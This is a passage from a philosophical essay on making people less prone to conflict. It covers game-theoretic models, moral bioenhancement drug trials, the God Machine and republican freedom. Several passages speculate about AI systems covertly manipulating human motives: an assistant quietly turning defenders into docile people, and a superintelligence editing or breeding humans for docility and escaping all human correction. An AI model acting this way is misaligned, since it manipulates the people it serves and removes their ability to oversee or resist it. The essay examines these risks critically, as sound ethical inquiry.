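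The benefits could also be very unequal if only one side changed. In another version of Fearon's model, country A takes as much as it likes and country B must accept this or fight. When war would cost B $20, B will fight if it is left with less than $30, so A takes $70. Suppose B's citizens come to hate violence so much that war would cost them the equivalent of $45. B will now accept $5, so A can take $95. As long as A knows how much war would cost B, there is no war in either case, so the change leaves B's citizens $25 worse off without preventing a war.

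### Whose motives would have to change

In his 2019 paper, Bostrom asks what could protect a "vulnerable world". In such a world, some future technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments became far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. One possible protection is "preference modification", or changing people's motives so that fewer would use the technology destructively. How much this would help depends on the type of danger.

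| Danger | Example | Whose motives matter | How much changing them would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home | The few people anywhere who would use it | Little, unless the change reaches almost all of them |
| Striking first becomes attractive | Either superpower could destroy the other's missiles in a surprise attack | The leaders of a few states | A great deal |
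| Small harms add up | Global warming is several times worse than it is now | A large part of the world's population | Little, unless people become far more altruistic |

Bostrom is most hopeful about the second danger, because it may involve only two countries or a handful. He says a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Fearon's analysis partly supports this. He argues that if neither side wanted to attack unless the other did, they should be able to settle the matter by talking. But each would have to know this about the other, and an aggressive state has reason to claim that it is peaceful. A change in what one side wants would therefore do much less good if the other side couldn't verify it.

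The third danger has little to do with any appetite for conflict, so a peaceful population could still ruin itself this way. Suppose everyone could save 1% of their income by doing something slightly harmful, and civilisation would collapse if half the world did it. Bostrom thinks that 1% might be more than enough to tempt half the world. If people became so much more altruistic that it took a 2% saving to tempt half of them, this would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1% and 2%.

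The first danger comes from the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be. Causing a catastrophe might take one person, or thousands acting separately. Bostrom suggests treating each tenfold range as about equally likely, so the number of people needed is as likely to be between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000.

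He doesn't spell out the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. He thinks that more than one person in a million may belong to this group, which would be at least 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. With 8,000 destroyers, catastrophe follows if the weapon requires anything from 1 to 8,000 of them. On a scale of tenfold steps, this range covers log<sub>10</sub>(8,000) ≈ 3.9 steps. Halving the group to 4,000 makes the world safe only from weapons that need between 4,000 and 8,000 people, and this covers log<sub>10</sub>(2) ≈ 0.3 of a step. The risk falls by

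0.3 / 3.9 ≈ 8%

Halving the number of destroyers would cut the risk by 10% if the range covered three tenfold steps, and by 5% if it covered six. Even removing 99 in every 100 destroyers would eliminate only two of the 3.9 steps, or about half the risk. The estimate depends on Bostrom's guess about how destructive such weapons might be. If the weapons were likely to need thousands of users, halving the number of destroyers would reduce the risk more.

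There are two reasons to be more hopeful. A new weapon might at first require rare skills and equipment, so that only a few hundred laboratory workers could use it. Screening them carefully would then reduce the risk for several years while governments prepared other defences. If many people became slightly more benevolent, their countries might also cooperate better and agree to stronger controls on dangerous technology. Bostrom mentions this indirect benefit only in a note, but it could matter more than the direct one. He considers preference modification a useful addition to other defences, but one that would offer very partial protection on its own unless someone re-engineered human nature throughout the world.

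### If only some people become peaceable

The hawk-dove game, a simple model, shows why making only some people more peaceful may reduce conflict less than hoped. Biologists devised it to explain why animals of the same species often hold back in fights. Suppose people meet in pairs over a prize worth 4 points, and an injury takes away 10. Hawks always fight. Doves share the prize with other doves and give way to hawks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or being injured, so each averages 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 points.

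| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | −3 | 4 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 2 |

If h is the share of hawks, a hawk gets −3h + 4(1 − h) = 4 − 7h on average and a dove gets 2(1 − h). These are equal at h = 0.4, where everyone averages 1.2. With fewer hawks than this, people do better by fighting than by giving way, so more of them become hawks. With more, some hawks do better by becoming doves. The population therefore settles at 40% hawks.

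If everyone were a dove, each would get 2 instead of 1.2. But a single hawk among them would get 4 from every meeting, so anyone who could still choose to fight would have a strong reason to.

Now suppose a treatment turns half the population into permanent doves, while everyone else goes on doing whatever benefits them most. The share of hawks still settles at 40%, because four-fifths of the untreated people now find it advantageous to fight. Nobody is better off, and the treated people have lost the option of fighting. The treatment has no lasting effect on the amount of fighting until it reaches more than 60% of the population.

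Beyond that point, a supporter of pacification can reasonably reply that the people who give up fighting also gain. If 90% of people are permanent doves and the rest are hawks, the doves average 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, up from 1.2, although the hawks average more, at 4 − 0.7 = 3.3. However, each meeting in the game starts afresh. In real life, hawks could use their winnings from one meeting to buy weapons or allies for the next, and they might eventually leave the doves with less than 1.8.

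The game also leaves out defenders, who share peacefully but fight back when attacked. If everyone is a defender, nobody starts a fight and everyone gets 2, just as in a population of doves. But a lone hawk among defenders averages −3, because everyone it meets resists. This seems the best argument for removing aggression while keeping the readiness to confront wrongs. Fearon describes something similar among states, where a small group such as the Finns or the Chechens may fight a losing war against a much larger power to show others that it is hard to subjugate.

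Defenders could disappear without anyone noticing, because when there are no hawks, defenders and doves behave identically and do equally well. Suppose an assistant gradually turned defenders into doves. If d is the share of doves, a lone hawk would get 4d − 3(1 − d) = 7d − 3, which is more than the 2 that everyone else gets once d is above 5/7 (about 71%). Anyone who judged the assistant by the amount of fighting would see nothing wrong until most of the defenders had gone.

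Real people are more varied than hawks and doves, and they can call the police, who make fighting less rewarding without changing anyone's motives. But countries have no reliable police force above them, so the hawk-dove game describes them better than it describes neighbours. An AI system with its own aims could also act as a hawk, so even pacifying every human might not bring peace.

### AI systems that already reduce hostility

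Some AI systems already help people get on with opponents. One is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Members of a small group write their opinions on a political question, and the system drafts a statement that it predicts they will all endorse. They criticise the draft, and the system revises it. In experiments in Britain, people generally preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

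This looks more like option (b) than option (c). People's views on a particular question moved closer together after they read a statement they could criticise or reject. Such agreement removes an occasion for conflict, but someone who reaches it may be just as ready to fight about the next question. The system also depends on people being willing to say where they disagree.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report an experiment on X that changed how people felt about their political opponents. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, 1,256 people installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they read. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or contempt for democratic principles. The extension moved these posts down the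 feed for some people and up for others.

After ten days, people who saw less hostility felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points cooler, according to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works. The extension didn't remove any posts, so people could still find them all by scrolling further.

A change of 2 points is small, but the intervention was also small. It affected only what people saw on one website for ten days, and nobody tried to argue with them. The change was also in feeling, which is different from motive. People may have felt warmer simply because fewer posts provoked them, just as Owen would be calmer if somebody stopped telling him what Ruth had said. Feelings moved in both directions, which fits this explanation, since people seem to have reacted to what they saw.

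The experiment still matters for the appetite for conflict because whoever controls the feed can use the same method to raise or lower hostility. A company could use it to calm people before an election or to stir them up. Moving hostile posts down could also hide justified complaints about the other party, if they read much like insults. Users would then have fewer occasions to confront real wrongs, even if they were just as ready to do so.

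To find out whether an AI system had changed people's motives, researchers would have to provoke them after they had stopped using it. They could show participants a new insult from the other party and, separately, a clear case of someone cheating them. Participants who stayed calm about the insult but still challenged the cheat would have lost some group hostility and stayed willing to confront wrongs. If participants let both pass, the system would have made them calmer but also easier to exploit.

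## Changing human psychology to make people more peaceable

The treatment in option (d) would make Owen less angry without changing his surroundings, whereas moving hostile posts down a feed gives people less to be angry about. Such treatments, which supporters sometimes call upgrades, alter dispositions directly through drugs, brain stimulation, gene editing or embryo selection, without first persuading people through argument. Philosophers use the term moral enhancement for altering people's psychology to make them behave or judge better morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* notes that the line between biological and ordinary methods is blurry, since prayer and meditation can have the same physical effects as drugs.

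### Early proposals

In *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967), the novelist Arthur Koestler asked scientists for a drug to save humanity from itself. He thought two parts of the human brain work badly together, and he traced the worst violence to unselfishness, because people who would never kill for their own gain may do it for a nation or a creed. According to Time's review, *Request for Survival*, many scientists thought an outsider had no right to criticise their findings.

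Two years later the Yale physiologist José Delgado called for a "psychocivilized society", which would use brain science to control aggression. He had put electrodes into the brains of animals and patients and could switch them on by radio. *Neurorights in History* (Schleim, 2021) describes the results. Delgado used the electrodes to stop a charging bull. He also stimulated the dominant monkey in a colony for five seconds every minute for an hour. Its face looked more peaceful, and the other monkeys began to wander round the cage without showing it the usual respect. Stimulation could also cause violence. One patient, a young woman with epilepsy, was happily singing and playing the guitar when Delgado switched on an electrode. Seven seconds later she threw the guitar away and attacked the wall.

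Elliot Valenstein, another brain-stimulation researcher, answered Delgado in 1973. He suspected that the current had interrupted the bull's movements in general rather than made it less aggressive. He also denied that the brain has a separate part for harmful aggression that surgeons could suppress without weakening anything desirable. He feared that people would blame violence on diseased brains and stop looking for what was wrong with society.

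Kenneth Clark, a psychologist whose research had helped end segregation in American schools, was president of the American Psychological Association in 1971 when he proposed that the world's leaders be required to take medication to curb their aggression. Time's *A Pill for Peace?* objected that if the pills were voluntary, the leaders who most needed them would refuse, and if they were compulsory, whoever handed them out would become the real ruler. The psychologist Karl Pribram remarked that rational people start most wars, not enraged ones, which fits Fearon's later analysis. In *Kenneth Clark*, an oral history interview from Columbia University, Clark remembered people "being horrified all over the world" and said the proposal was probably the most misunderstood idea he had ever communicated.

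The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1971) was friendlier and wrote to congratulate Clark on "a wonderful metaphor". But he pointed out that a virus that turned people into pacifists would be the ideal biological weapon, so any country would resist it to the death. He suggested, perhaps not quite seriously, that a better drug would abolish altruism, because appeals to altruism cause most of the mischief in the world. If he and Koestler were right, making people more caring could make some conflicts worse.

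By the end of the 1970s, public outcry and official investigations had stopped behaviour-modification programmes in American public institutions. The controversy over psychosurgery also hastened the end of work like Delgado's, according to *Criminal Minds*.

### The modern argument

Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, revived the subject by arguing that it is sometimes permissible for people to use biological means to improve their own motives. Philosophers disagree about which motives are good, so he looks for emotions that interfere with nearly all the motives that might count as good. Violent rage at a mild provocation, for example, makes it harder both to reason and to sympathise. Douglas calls such emotions "counter-moral" and thinks that weakening them would often be an improvement, whichever moral theory is true. He grants that some situations require rage, as when someone sees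 a stranger being attacked in the street, but thinks these are occasional.

Douglas gives the example of Smith, who can take a pill that weakens one of these emotions. The pill has no side effects, and Smith chooses it freely and for good reasons. Owen, who hates his temper, is in much the same position. Nobody would object if he calmed himself by reflection and effort, and Douglas can't find a reason why a pill should be worse. Being artificial doesn't set the pill apart, since education is artificial too.

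Douglas also asks whether better motives invite exploitation. In one example, two fishermen, Jack and Jim, agree to limit their catches. If Jim knows that Jack will overfish anyway, he does best to hold back, scoring 5 points instead of 1. If he knows that Jack will keep his word, he does best to cheat, scoring 11 points instead of 10, so Jack's honesty gives him a reason to be dishonest. With slightly different payoffs the opposite happens, so Douglas doubts that enhancement would increase cheating overall. But the hawk-dove game has the same pattern as the fishing example, because fighting is the best response to someone who gives way. Douglas's argument is therefore least reassuring about enhancement that makes people less willing to fight.

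The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu make a much more ambitious case. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, where people could affect only their immediate surroundings.
2. Technology now allows a few people, and may soon allow millions of individuals, to cause harm on a global scale.
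3. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
4. Among billions of people, some will want to cause such harm unless humanity becomes far more moral.
5. Education and other traditional methods probably can't improve people enough to prevent it.
6. So scientists should urgently look for biological methods.

The philosopher John Harris disputes the third step. He cites a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people aboard, and probably saved them all within minutes. Persson and Savulescu reply that such opportunities are rare and arise only when something already threatens many lives, whereas most drivers could kill several people on any day they chose. They add that smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century and that eradicating it took a ten-year programme covering every country, while someone who deliberately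 released the virus could do comparable damage far more quickly. They seem to be right, but their point is an equally good argument for keeping dangerous materials out of people's hands.

On the fifth step, Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, points to racism, which he says education, public disapproval and law have greatly reduced within a century. A supporter of biological methods can reply that a century is too long to wait and that many racists remain. The second point is also a problem for supporters, because if the danger comes from a handful of people, a treatment has to reach nearly all of them, as Bostrom's estimate suggests. This helps explain why Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. They have since put more weight on combining it with education and better institutions.

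### What treatments have done so far

Drugs can calm some unusually aggressive people. In a 2009 trial by Emil Coccaro and colleagues, 100 people with repeated explosive outbursts took either the antidepressant fluoxetine or a placebo. The drug reduced aggression more than the placebo, but only 46% of those taking it recovered fully or partly. A man like Owen might benefit if his temper is bad enough to count as a disorder. The trial provides little evidence on whether the drug would calm people with ordinary tempers.

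In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave about 30 healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on the brain chemical serotonin, and compared its effects with those of a placebo and another drug. On citalopram, people were more likely to say that it is wrong to kill one person to save several, at least when the killing was up close and vivid. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in the money-splitting game that Mounk and Fukuyama discuss, where refusing is a costly way to punish the person who made the offer. The drug seems to have made people more reluctant to hurt anyone, including someone treating them unfairly.

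This experiment was small, but the drug had the side effect that a critic of pacification would predict. In hawk-dove terms, it moved people from defenders towards doves.

A larger study by Crockett's group in 2015 supports the idea that citalopram increases aversion to harm. Participants could pay to reduce the number of painful electric shocks that they or a stranger would receive. Those on a placebo paid about 44 pence per shock to spare the stranger, and those on citalopram paid about 73 pence. The citalopram group also paid more to spare themselves, about 60 pence per shock compared with 35. The whole study had 175 participants, about half of them in the citalopram experiment. It used a different task from the 2010 study, so it isn't a direct replication of the results on moral dilemmas or unfair offers.

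Results from a single dose may not carry over to daily life. Researchers who followed about 850,000 Swedes prescribed antidepressants of this type found that those aged 15 to 24 had more convictions for violent crime while taking them than while not taking them. The depression that led to the prescription might explain this, but one would expect fewer convictions if the drugs made people more peaceable.

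Researchers have also tried passing a weak current through the front of the brain, using electrodes on the scalp. In a 2018 trial by Olivia Choy and colleagues, 81 adults had one session of real or sham stimulation. The next day, those who had received the real current said they were less likely to commit the assaults described in two stories. But the groups didn't differ significantly on a task meant to measure aggressive behaviour, sticking pins into a picture of a doll. A study of 41 men in Spanish prisons found that they rated themselves as less aggressive after three sessions, but prisoners have obvious reasons to say so. Results since then have been mixed. Surgeons have also implanted electrodes deep in the brains of a few patients with extreme aggression that nothing else had helped. Many of these patients reportedly improved, though most of the studies had no comparison group.

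Oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, once looked like a promising way to make people kinder. In experiments that Carsten De Dreu and colleagues published in 2010 and 2011, Dutch men sniffed either oxytocin or a placebo. Those who had oxytocin favoured their own group more. For example, they were less willing to sacrifice one man to save five others if he had a Dutch name than if he had an Arab or German one. This would support Koestler and Lederberg, since a drug that strengthens loyalty could make group conflict worse. However, each experiment had only several dozen participants, and the wider field has had trouble replicating its results. A well-known 2005 study reported that oxytocin increases trust, but when Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the test with 677 men in 2020, they found no overall effect.

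Genetics doesn't offer a quick way to make people more peaceable either. Twin and adoption studies show that genes contribute to aggression, and Douglas mentions early evidence about a variant of one gene, MAOA. But such traits generally depend on a great many variants with tiny effects, most of which probably also affect other traits. Choosing embryos also wouldn't change anyone already alive.

No existing treatment comes close to a general cure for aggression. The best results are in patients with unusual problems. In healthy people, the effects are mostly small and brief, and researchers have mainly measured them with questionnaires and games. Nobody has shown that a treatment makes ordinary people less violent for years without also making them less willing to stand up for themselves.

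### The freedom to do wrong

Even if a treatment worked, Harris would still worry about freedom. He argues that without the freedom to do wrong, doing right would be neither a choice nor a virtue, and he quotes Milton's God, who made humans "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall".

Persson and Savulescu reply with a dilemma. If people are free even though earlier causes fully determine what they do, then a treatment just changes some of those causes, and someone who has become kinder is as free as someone who was born kind. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, then no treatment fully determines them either, and people keep their freedom to fall. This is a good answer for Smith, who chose his pill. It is less convincing for a person who had no choice, because it applies equally to Smith and to someone who unknowingly swallowed the pill in his soup,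 and by Ammann's test the difference between them matters most.

In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend their best-known thought experiment, the God Machine, which goes further than any pill. It is a computer that monitors every human mind. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes the decision within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It doesn't prevent lesser wrongs like petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse. The machine would let Ruth and Owen keep shouting over the hedge, but would intervene if one of them was about to decide to kill the other.

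Persson and Savulescu don't expect anyone to build the machine, and they don't count it as moral enhancement, since it doesn't change people's motives. They use it to ask whether most people's horror at the idea is rational. In their view, the machine takes nothing important from someone who never considers murder. They compare such a person to a man who stays in a room because he wants to, unaware that the door is locked. They argue that he stays freely because the lock plays no part in his decision.

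Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answers with the case of a traveller whose government has secretly cancelled his passport. He never tries to leave the country, so he never finds out, but he still seems to have lost something. Harris also imagines a seriously ill woman who keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case her suffering becomes unbearable. If the machine replaced them with sugar pills, she would have lost the means to end her life, even if she never tried to use it.

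Both sides may be right. The man in the room stays freely, but he has still lost an option. The passport and the painkillers matter because people may have good reason to travel or to choose when to die. It is much harder to say what anyone loses by being unable to torture a child. Harris thinks that people learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people can learn from mistakes such as tax evasion, and that some lessons do too much harm to the victims.

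A greater problem is who would write the list of forbidden acts. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it, but they would make some entries permanent. The machine would also change the minds of assembly members who were about to alter those entries. A mistake in the permanent list could then remain because no one would still want to correct it. Harris adds that a machine intelligent enough for the job might decide for itself, for instance, that future children would face fewer temptations if they were blind.

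Even so, the God Machine has one advantage over a pacifying drug, in that it takes away a few terrible options but leaves people's anger, ambition and sense of injustice alone. They could still strike, sue and protest. Whether they could also overthrow a tyrant by force would depend on whether the machine classified killing him as an act to prevent.

### What would count as an improvement

People disagree about what morality requires, so they can disagree about whether citalopram improved moral judgement in the experiment. More people on the drug would let several people die to avoid killing one. Someone who thinks that numbers matter most will say that the drug made their judgements worse, while someone who thinks that killing the innocent is always wrong will say that it made them better. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes a warning by the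 philosopher Nicholas Agar that people also disagree about which mental processes morality depends on.

The philosopher David DeGrazia proposes first correcting faults that every reasonable moral view condemns, such as sadism, a lack of empathy and prejudice against outsiders. This would justify treating some of Ruth's hostility to Owen's family, but it doesn't settle how ready people should be to fight, which pacifists and soldiers have long disagreed about. The right change also varies from person to person. Douglas notes that more sympathy could improve someone who feels little of it, but not someone already overwhelmed by it, so giving everyone the same treatment would make some people worse.

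Supporters suspect that many objections come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In 2006 Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to check for this, which they called the reversal test. People who think that reducing a trait would be bad are asked whether increasing it would be bad too. If they say yes, they must believe that the present level is about the best possible, and they should be able to explain why, since it would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

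Hardly anyone wants people to be more aggressive, so those who oppose making them less aggressive need a reason to keep the current level. Evolution doesn't provide a good one, because it favoured whatever helped people's ancestors to reproduce, which is a poor guide to what suits a world with nuclear weapons. A better reason is that the change would be risky and hard to undo, but that supports small, reversible trials rather than leaving everyone as they are forever.

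The test gives different results for the four motives that make up the appetite for conflict. The answers below are only those that seem most common or easiest to defend.

| Motive | Would less be worse? | Would more be worse? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Opponents of treatment say yes | Nearly everyone says yes | Opponents must explain why today's level is best |
| Group hostility | Few people say yes | Nearly everyone says yes | There is a good case for reducing it |
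| Love of contest | People disagree | People disagree | The test settles little |
| Readiness to confront wrongs | Most people say yes | Many people say no | There may be a case for increasing it |

Someone who doesn't want to be less ready to confront wrongs, and would gladly be more ready, isn't showing status quo bias. So the test would give only limited support to a drug that reduced all four motives at once.

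Bostrom and Ord also propose a second version, the double reversal test. Suppose a pollutant is about to make everyone more quarrelsome, and a safe, permanent treatment would cancel its effect. Most people would probably accept the treatment. Years later the pollution clears, and because the treatment is permanent, people are about to become calmer than they are today. If nobody would then want a second treatment to restore the old level of quarrelling, it is hard to see why the lower level would be bad now. This is a strong argument against anyone who objects only to the result. It doesn't address objections to how the change would come about, since someone can agree that a calmer world would be better and still refuse to let others make them calmer.

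### Compulsory and secret treatment

If only universal treatment would work, governments would have to deal with people who refuse. Parker Crutchfield argues in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* that compulsory treatment should be secret. He assumes that a safe and effective treatment exists, though he admits that none does yet, and that nothing else can prevent a catastrophe. Treatment would then be a public health measure, like vaccination. Doctors could give it to children along with their vaccines without telling the parents or recording it, and only a few people would know about the programme. Fewer people would escape treatment, and nobody would suffer from knowing they had been treated against their will.

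In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good*, Crutchfield (2021) argues that moral enhancement should be both compulsory and secret. He grants that secrecy would be worse for openness and trust, but he thinks that safety, liberty and equality have counted for more in moral philosophy. He also notes that a reader who can't accept secret treatment may conclude that it should be voluntary, or that nobody should have it.

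Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, replies that secrecy would have to reduce the risk greatly to outweigh its drawbacks, and nobody knows whether it would. Only about 3% of people in Britain refused a Covid vaccine in the summer of 2021. Disguising it as a flu vaccine would have reached those people too, but the damage to trust could have been catastrophic if the public had found out. Austin-Eames adds that many people might be pleased to learn that they and their neighbours were becoming morally better. Secrecy would also prevent people from refusing the treatment.

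Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to find. If treated children grew up unusually timid, their doctors would have no reason to connect the timidity with an injection that wasn't in their records. The few people who ran the programme would have unchecked power over everyone, as Time worried in 1971. A foreign government that discovered the programme might suspect that the treatment was meant for its own population, and react as Lederberg predicted.

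### What AI could add

Persson and Savulescu don't want to pause science until people improve, because finding the treatments requires science. AI could speed up that search by proposing drugs, analysing recordings of brain activity and predicting side effects. But they list AI among the technologies that could do catastrophic harm, and research tools that help to find a calming drug may also help to find a weapon. AI would also not remove the slowest step, which is testing the long-term effects. Finding out whether children who take a drug still defend their friends at the age of 25 could take 20 years.

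AI might do more to fit a treatment to the individual. Valenstein pointed out that brains differ, that the same stimulation can affect people differently depending on their personality and situation, and that the effects change as the person learns. A system that recorded brain activity and adjusted the current from moment to moment could address some of these problems. Delgado's implants could already record and stimulate. For Owen, such a device might work much better than a pill, but whoever controlled it would have continuing access to his moods.

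*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes a non-biological approach, an AI that would help people make better moral decisions. It would work somewhat like an ideal observer, an imaginary impartial judge who knows all the relevant facts, but would take account of the user's own moral principles. If Ruth asked it about the strip, it might tell her that her demands on Owen were inconsistent with what she expected of everyone else. She could weigh this advice and reject it, so the proposal is more like option (b) than option (d). The main danger is that she would get used to obeying the AI. Some philosophers therefore prefer an AI that asks questions, as Socrates did, and leaves the answers to the user.

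A powerful AI might also change people to suit itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, think it unlikely that such an AI would want to preserve humanity. If it did, they expect it to be selective, just as people campaign for pandas and ignore the giant earwig. It might create humans with "music or loneliness edited out of them". Many people would gladly lose loneliness but be appalled to lose music, a distinction that an AI with different tastes might not make. The forum post *Are we the Wolves now?* imagines a slower method, in which an AI breeds people for docility the way people bred dogs from wolves.

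An AI could have its own reasons to remove people's appetite for conflict, such as finding quarrelsome people hard to manage, though this is speculation about systems that don't exist. It might make the same change that a well-meaning reformer would choose, and the people changed might be just as pleased with the result. Someone who supports the change would therefore need to ask who was making it and whether anyone could still stop them.

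### Losing aggression without losing daring

In Stanisław Lem's novel *Return from the Stars* (1961), the astronaut Hal Bregg comes home after a voyage that has lasted ten years for him and 127 years on Earth. Every child now undergoes "betrization", a treatment that makes people unable to kill and revolted by the idea. War and murder have disappeared, but so has the taste for danger, and people see no point in exploring space. They are frightened of Bregg, who has never had the treatment.

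Lem decided that violence and daring would disappear together, so his story isn't evidence that they must. Technology has also made accidents almost impossible in Bregg's new world, and people who never face danger might lose their taste for it even without the treatment. In that case, their daring might return if they had something dangerous and worthwhile to do.

Many mountaineers and firefighters are gentle, but their gentleness developed alongside all their other traits. A drug acts on brain chemistry that serves many purposes, and it may not be able to reproduce the same combination. Harris doubts that any treatment could weaken people's misplaced aversions without also weakening their aversion to someone who tortures those they love. In a 1985 book, he had asked what love would be like without any aggression towards those who would destroy the people one loves. He says he would welcome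 a treatment precise enough to avoid the problem.

Persson and Savulescu are more hopeful, because they want people to feel more sympathy when there is reason to. They point out that women in general have more sympathy than men, and suggest making men more like women in this way. This gives us at least some idea of what the result would be like. But increasing sympathy is different from reducing aggression, and it could make someone quicker to confront a bully.

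Researchers could settle some of these questions by giving volunteers a reversible treatment for several years and then provoking them, as they might provoke people who had used a calming AI system. They could also check whether the volunteers still helped strangers in trouble and took risks for things they cared about. If the only change was that volunteers became slower to retaliate, Valenstein's claim that aggression can't be removed without affecting other traits would look doubtful. The citalopram result is a small piece of evidence for his claim.

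Lem came to dislike the idea behind his novel. In *Chance and Order*, an autobiographical essay from 1984, he called its treatment of social evil too primitive. He argued that even if a drug could stop people from deliberately hurting each other, it couldn't remove unintended harm, which comes from the conflicts and contradictions of society.

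## Whether a contented and peaceable people could still be free

Betrization would protect tyrants too, since nobody who had been through it could bring himself to kill one. The political argument against removing the appetite for conflict extends this point:

1. People who hold power behave better when others might resist them.
2. Resisting requires a willingness to confront.
3. Removing the appetite for conflict would remove that willingness.
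4. People who had lost it would not want it back.
5. So the change could be permanent, whoever held power, human or machine.

The argument allows that the powerful might keep everyone safe and comfortable. It would then be less obvious what anybody had lost, but one answer is their freedom.

### Freedom under a kind master

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. This view is called republican after the Roman republic, where a slave was considered unfree even if his master was kind.

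Pettit contrasts his view of freedom with two others. Thomas Hobbes held that people are free if nothing stops them from doing what they want to do. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin thought that freedom requires every option to be open, including those a person doesn't want. Pettit also requires that no one else have the power to close those options.

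The three views disagree sharply about preference change, as the probabilities in Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, make clear. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Ruth will try to cancel her assistant, and a 90% chance that the company would stop her if she tried. It won't interfere if she keeps the service. Her chance of meeting interference is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45

Now suppose the assistant makes Ruth so contented that the chance of her trying falls to 2%. The chance that she tries and is stopped drops to 1.8%, so on Hobbes's view she is much freer. Berlin would say that nothing has improved, because the company would still stop 90% of attempts. He would be satisfied if a kinder owner took over and would stop only 1%. For Pettit, Ruth would still depend on the owner's goodwill if that figure would return to 90% should the owner turn hostile. He argues that if freedom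 could rest on goodwill, people could free themselves by flattering whoever has power over them.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this view to superintelligent AI. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. Many researchers hope to make AI friendly enough for such a future to go well. Sparrow objects that a well-kept pet can run and play only because its owner allows it. A friendly AI might consult people before acting, but a benevolent dictator might do that too. Citizens can be free under a government because they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it, whereas people who worry about superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one. Sparrow therefore thinks a superintelligence would be our master even if it never wanted to harm us, and that this is a reason to reconsider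 building it.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that central banks can be independent without dominating anyone partly because legislators can change their mandate, and occasionally do. A formal right to overrule a superintelligence would be of little use if people could not exercise it in practice. People unwilling to confront anyone might be unable to exercise such a right even against a much weaker opponent. Sparrow's argument requires a superintelligence, but an ordinary company could dominate a population that never objected.

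Pettit says in a note that someone too timid to enjoy her free status is still not dominated, provided she has no good reason for fear or deference. So on his theory, a peaceable people could be free under good laws. But he also says that law can't protect people from domination unless they are brave enough to overcome timidity and "defiant enough to assert their rights". One timid woman can rely on braver neighbours to keep the courts and newspapers working, but if everyone is timid, they are free only for as long as those institutions happen to last.

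The theory fits option (c) less well. Pettit holds that deceiving people, or manipulating how they understand an option, reduces their freedom. But Ruth may still have all her options and understand them perfectly, and no longer care about one of them. To explain what is wrong here, a critic needs an idea of freedom that covers how people come to want things as well as what they can do.

### Whether a power that nobody uses matters

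Some philosophers doubt that domination is a separate kind of unfreedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, they regard it as an obscure way of talking about how secure people are against interference. They can say that if an AI is certain to leave Ruth alone, she is as free as anyone could be.

Republicans answer with the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so is beaten less and less. His life has improved, but it seems odd to say he is becoming free. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". The example is powerful partly because the master could change his mind, die or sell the slave. An AI whose goodwill could never fail would remove that danger, leaving only a complaint about people's status. People may reasonably disagree about how much that matters.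 But nobody can yet guarantee an AI's goodwill, so people have a strong reason to keep the ability to resist in case the designers were wrong.

Republican freedom isn't the only freedom worth having. The encyclopedia describes an imaginary community whose rules regulate every detail of life but give nobody arbitrary power. Few people would want to live there, and some might prefer a kind AI that left them alone.

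Another reply is that people are free when they govern themselves by desires they endorse. Someone who gambles but wishes he didn't has plenty of options, but a desire he doesn't want controls him. On this view, Owen becomes freer when he loses the temper he hates, and a whole people could become freer by losing a hatred they were ashamed of. This is a good reason to let Owen have the treatment but a poor reason to give it to Ruth, who is rather proud of her temper. Berlin also warned that rulers can use the idea to coerce people in the name of what they "really" want. And an AI assistant could both give people a desire and lead them to endorse it.

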